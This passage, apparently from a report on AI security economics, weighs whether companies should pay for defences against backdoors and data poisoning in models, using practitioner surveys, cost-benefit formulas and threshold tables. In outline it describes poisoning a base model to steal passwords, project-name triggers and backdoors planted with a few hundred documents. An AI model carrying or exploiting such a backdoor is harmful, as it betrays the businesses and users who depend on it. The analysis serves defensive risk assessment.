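Restricting access to data does not keep out insiders, either. The labellers who sabotaged their work had legitimate access. Human review helps catch crude errors, but the examples in *Phantom Transfer* looked harmless, so a reviewer would probably have approved most of them.

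The 2023 survey also partly supports practitioners who find the research unrealistic. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. In practice, companies tended to take either a large share or none of their data from public sources, and an attacker would control only a small part of the public data. Only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, so Grosse and colleagues describe the attack surface for backdoors as low.

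That figure probably understates the exposure, because victims may type the trigger themselves, and a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

The claim that nobody would bother to attack is strongest for a company that trains its own model on its own measurements. One participant in the 2022 survey used data from clinical studies that the company had conducted, and thought interference very unlikely. A company that uses someone else's model can be harmed by an attacker who has never heard of it. For example, someone who wants passwords from any business can poison a popular base model and wait for businesses to use it. But a backdoor that responds to one project's name will probably never harm a company unconnected to that project.

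### The argument for leaving specialised defences out

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which are built so that an outsider cannot reliably make them behave in a chosen way. Two of the three worked in industry, at the security company CrowdStrike and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

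They start from the observation that a defence which lowers accuracy does harm every day, whereas an attack may never come. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from an attacker. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack c_a. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice if

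c_a × p × (A − z) > c_n × (1 − p) × z.

The left side is the damage from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the damage from its extra ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally damaging, the condition reduces to z < pA. For example, if a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs come from attackers, the robust version must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying above 94.05%.

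Backdoor triggers are much rarer. If one prompt in a million mentions the targeted project, a defence that lowers the coding assistant's accuracy by one percentage point is worthwhile only if a triggered answer does about 10,600 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If an ordinary mistake costs $5 in programmer time to fix, a triggered answer would have to cost about $53,000 on average. A serious breach could easily cost more, but many planted flaws would never lead to one.

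Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That figure, like most of their reasoning about the drawbacks of defences, comes from work on evasion. Their argument applies less to filtering data or scanning a finished model, which take far less computation and need not make the model less accurate.

Instead, they recommend controls that are also useful for other reasons. A company can defend against poisoning by signing each training example together with its label, which makes later changes detectable. It can also have several people label the same example, keep old versions of the data to return to, and require a person to approve each new version of the model. They suggest that Microsoft could have avoided much of the trouble with Tay by reviewing what the chatbot was about to learn. They admit that signatures do not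 stop someone who poisons the data before the company collects it.

Their claim that poisoning is rare has weaker support. They put its probability at roughly zero for the average company, an estimate they say rests on their own judgement. They looked for real cases, mainly in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and found none in which an attacker with limited knowledge had poisoned a model. But they left out attacks that people carried out without automated methods, which excluded Tay, and their eight cases do not include the manipulated files at VirusTotal. They also cite a study in which poisoning was often ineffective, but it concerned facial recognition and came out before the experiments that planted backdoors in language models with a few hundred documents.

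Raff and colleagues advise governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on to assess their risks and make the most exposed models robust. They think an attacker could realistically compromise a supplier to attack its customers. They say other companies should at least include robustness in their long-term plans, because attackers will turn to models once easier routes are closed.

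### Hidden and shared risks

The calculation requires a value for p, the attack rate, but a company has no good way to measure it for a backdoor. Raff and colleagues suggest having experts check a random sample of the model's answers to set an upper limit on the rate. If 3,000 checked answers contain no attack, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all answers. This is useful against frequent attacks, but a backdoor's trigger could appear in only one in a million prompts, a thousand times less often than that limit.

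Experience does not correct the estimate either. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations that had experienced a circumvention or expected one had more protective measures in place, such as documentation and incident plans. Companies learn about burglary and ransomware this way because the damage is obvious, but a company whose model contains a working backdoor may not notice any damage.

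Adding up separate errors also doesn't account for the fact that losses from a shared model happen together. If a hundred companies use the same poisoned base model, one attacker can harm all of them in the same week, when investigators, replacement models and insurers' money are in short supply. Each company counts only its own losses, even though the customers who run its insecure software bear some of the damage and have no say in whether it buys a defence.

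A company cannot infer from a year without known attacks that its risk is low, and choices that suit each company may leave companies as a whole poorly protected. This does not prove that every company should buy a defence, because the unknown risk may be tiny and the money could instead be spent on stopping phishing, which certainly happens.

### When a defence pays

A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on who is making it. Suppose a defence costs C a year and removes a fraction e of the risk of a loss L. It pays for itself if the yearly probability of that loss without the defence is higher than

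C / (e × L).

The figures in this example are assumptions, not estimates. A defence costs $300,000 a year and halves the risk of a backdoor. For a small software company that would lose $20 million to a backdoor, the defence saves an average of $10 million times the yearly probability of that loss. It is therefore worth buying only if the probability is above 3%, or about one such loss every 33 years. For a model provider that would lose $2 billion, the threshold is only 0.03%, or one loss in more than 3,000 years. If both believe the yearly risk is 0.5%, the provider has good reason to buy the defence and the small company has good reason not to.

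The threshold changes if the defence is less effective or more expensive. The last column uses $2 million a year as the cost of a team of specialists, in line with the defence contractor's "millions".

| Loss from a backdoor | $300,000 a year, halves the risk | $300,000 a year, cuts the risk by a tenth | $2 million a year, halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3% | 15% | 20% |
| $2 billion | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.2% |

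A real company would struggle to estimate these numbers. C is uncertain because, as Abad and colleagues found, research papers seldom report what a defence costs to run, and success rates against old attacks are a poor guide to e. The choice of survey matters just as much. If the company takes IO's 26% as its yearly risk, the defence is worth its cost when the potential loss is above about $2.3 million. If it uses the 1.4% from Grosse and colleagues, and treats that as a yearly rate, the threshold rises to about $42 million.

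Cheaper controls can also make a specialised defence unnecessary. Suppose the small company faces a yearly risk of 4%, which is enough to justify the $300,000. If limiting what the coding assistant may do and scanning the code it writes would reduce the risk to 1%, the specialised defence is no longer worth the money once those controls are in place. A company that bought the specialised defence first might never learn that the cheaper controls would have been enough.

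The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $200,000. A company that would be bankrupted by a $20 million loss may sensibly pay more than $200,000 to avoid the risk, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss.

A loss of accuracy can reverse the comparison between the two companies. Suppose the provider earns $5 billion a year from its model, and a defence makes the model slightly worse and loses the provider 1% of that revenue. The defence now costs $50.3 million a year, which raises the threshold from 0.03% to about 5%. If the small company earns $10 million from its product and also loses 1%, its threshold rises only from 3% to 4%. A large provider therefore has good reason to pay for filters and scans that don't change the model, but also to refuse a defence that customers would notice.

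The provider's $2 billion loss could be the sum of 100 customers losing $20 million each. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the defence would save each customer an average of $50,000 a year, far less than the $300,000 it costs. It would save all of them together $5 million, so it makes sense for the provider to buy it once for everyone. But if the provider's contracts cap its total liability at $20 million, and it expects no other losses, the defence is again worth buying for the provider only if the yearly risk is above 3%. Neither the provider nor any single customer then has a financial reason to buy the defence, even though it would save them collectively far more than it costs.
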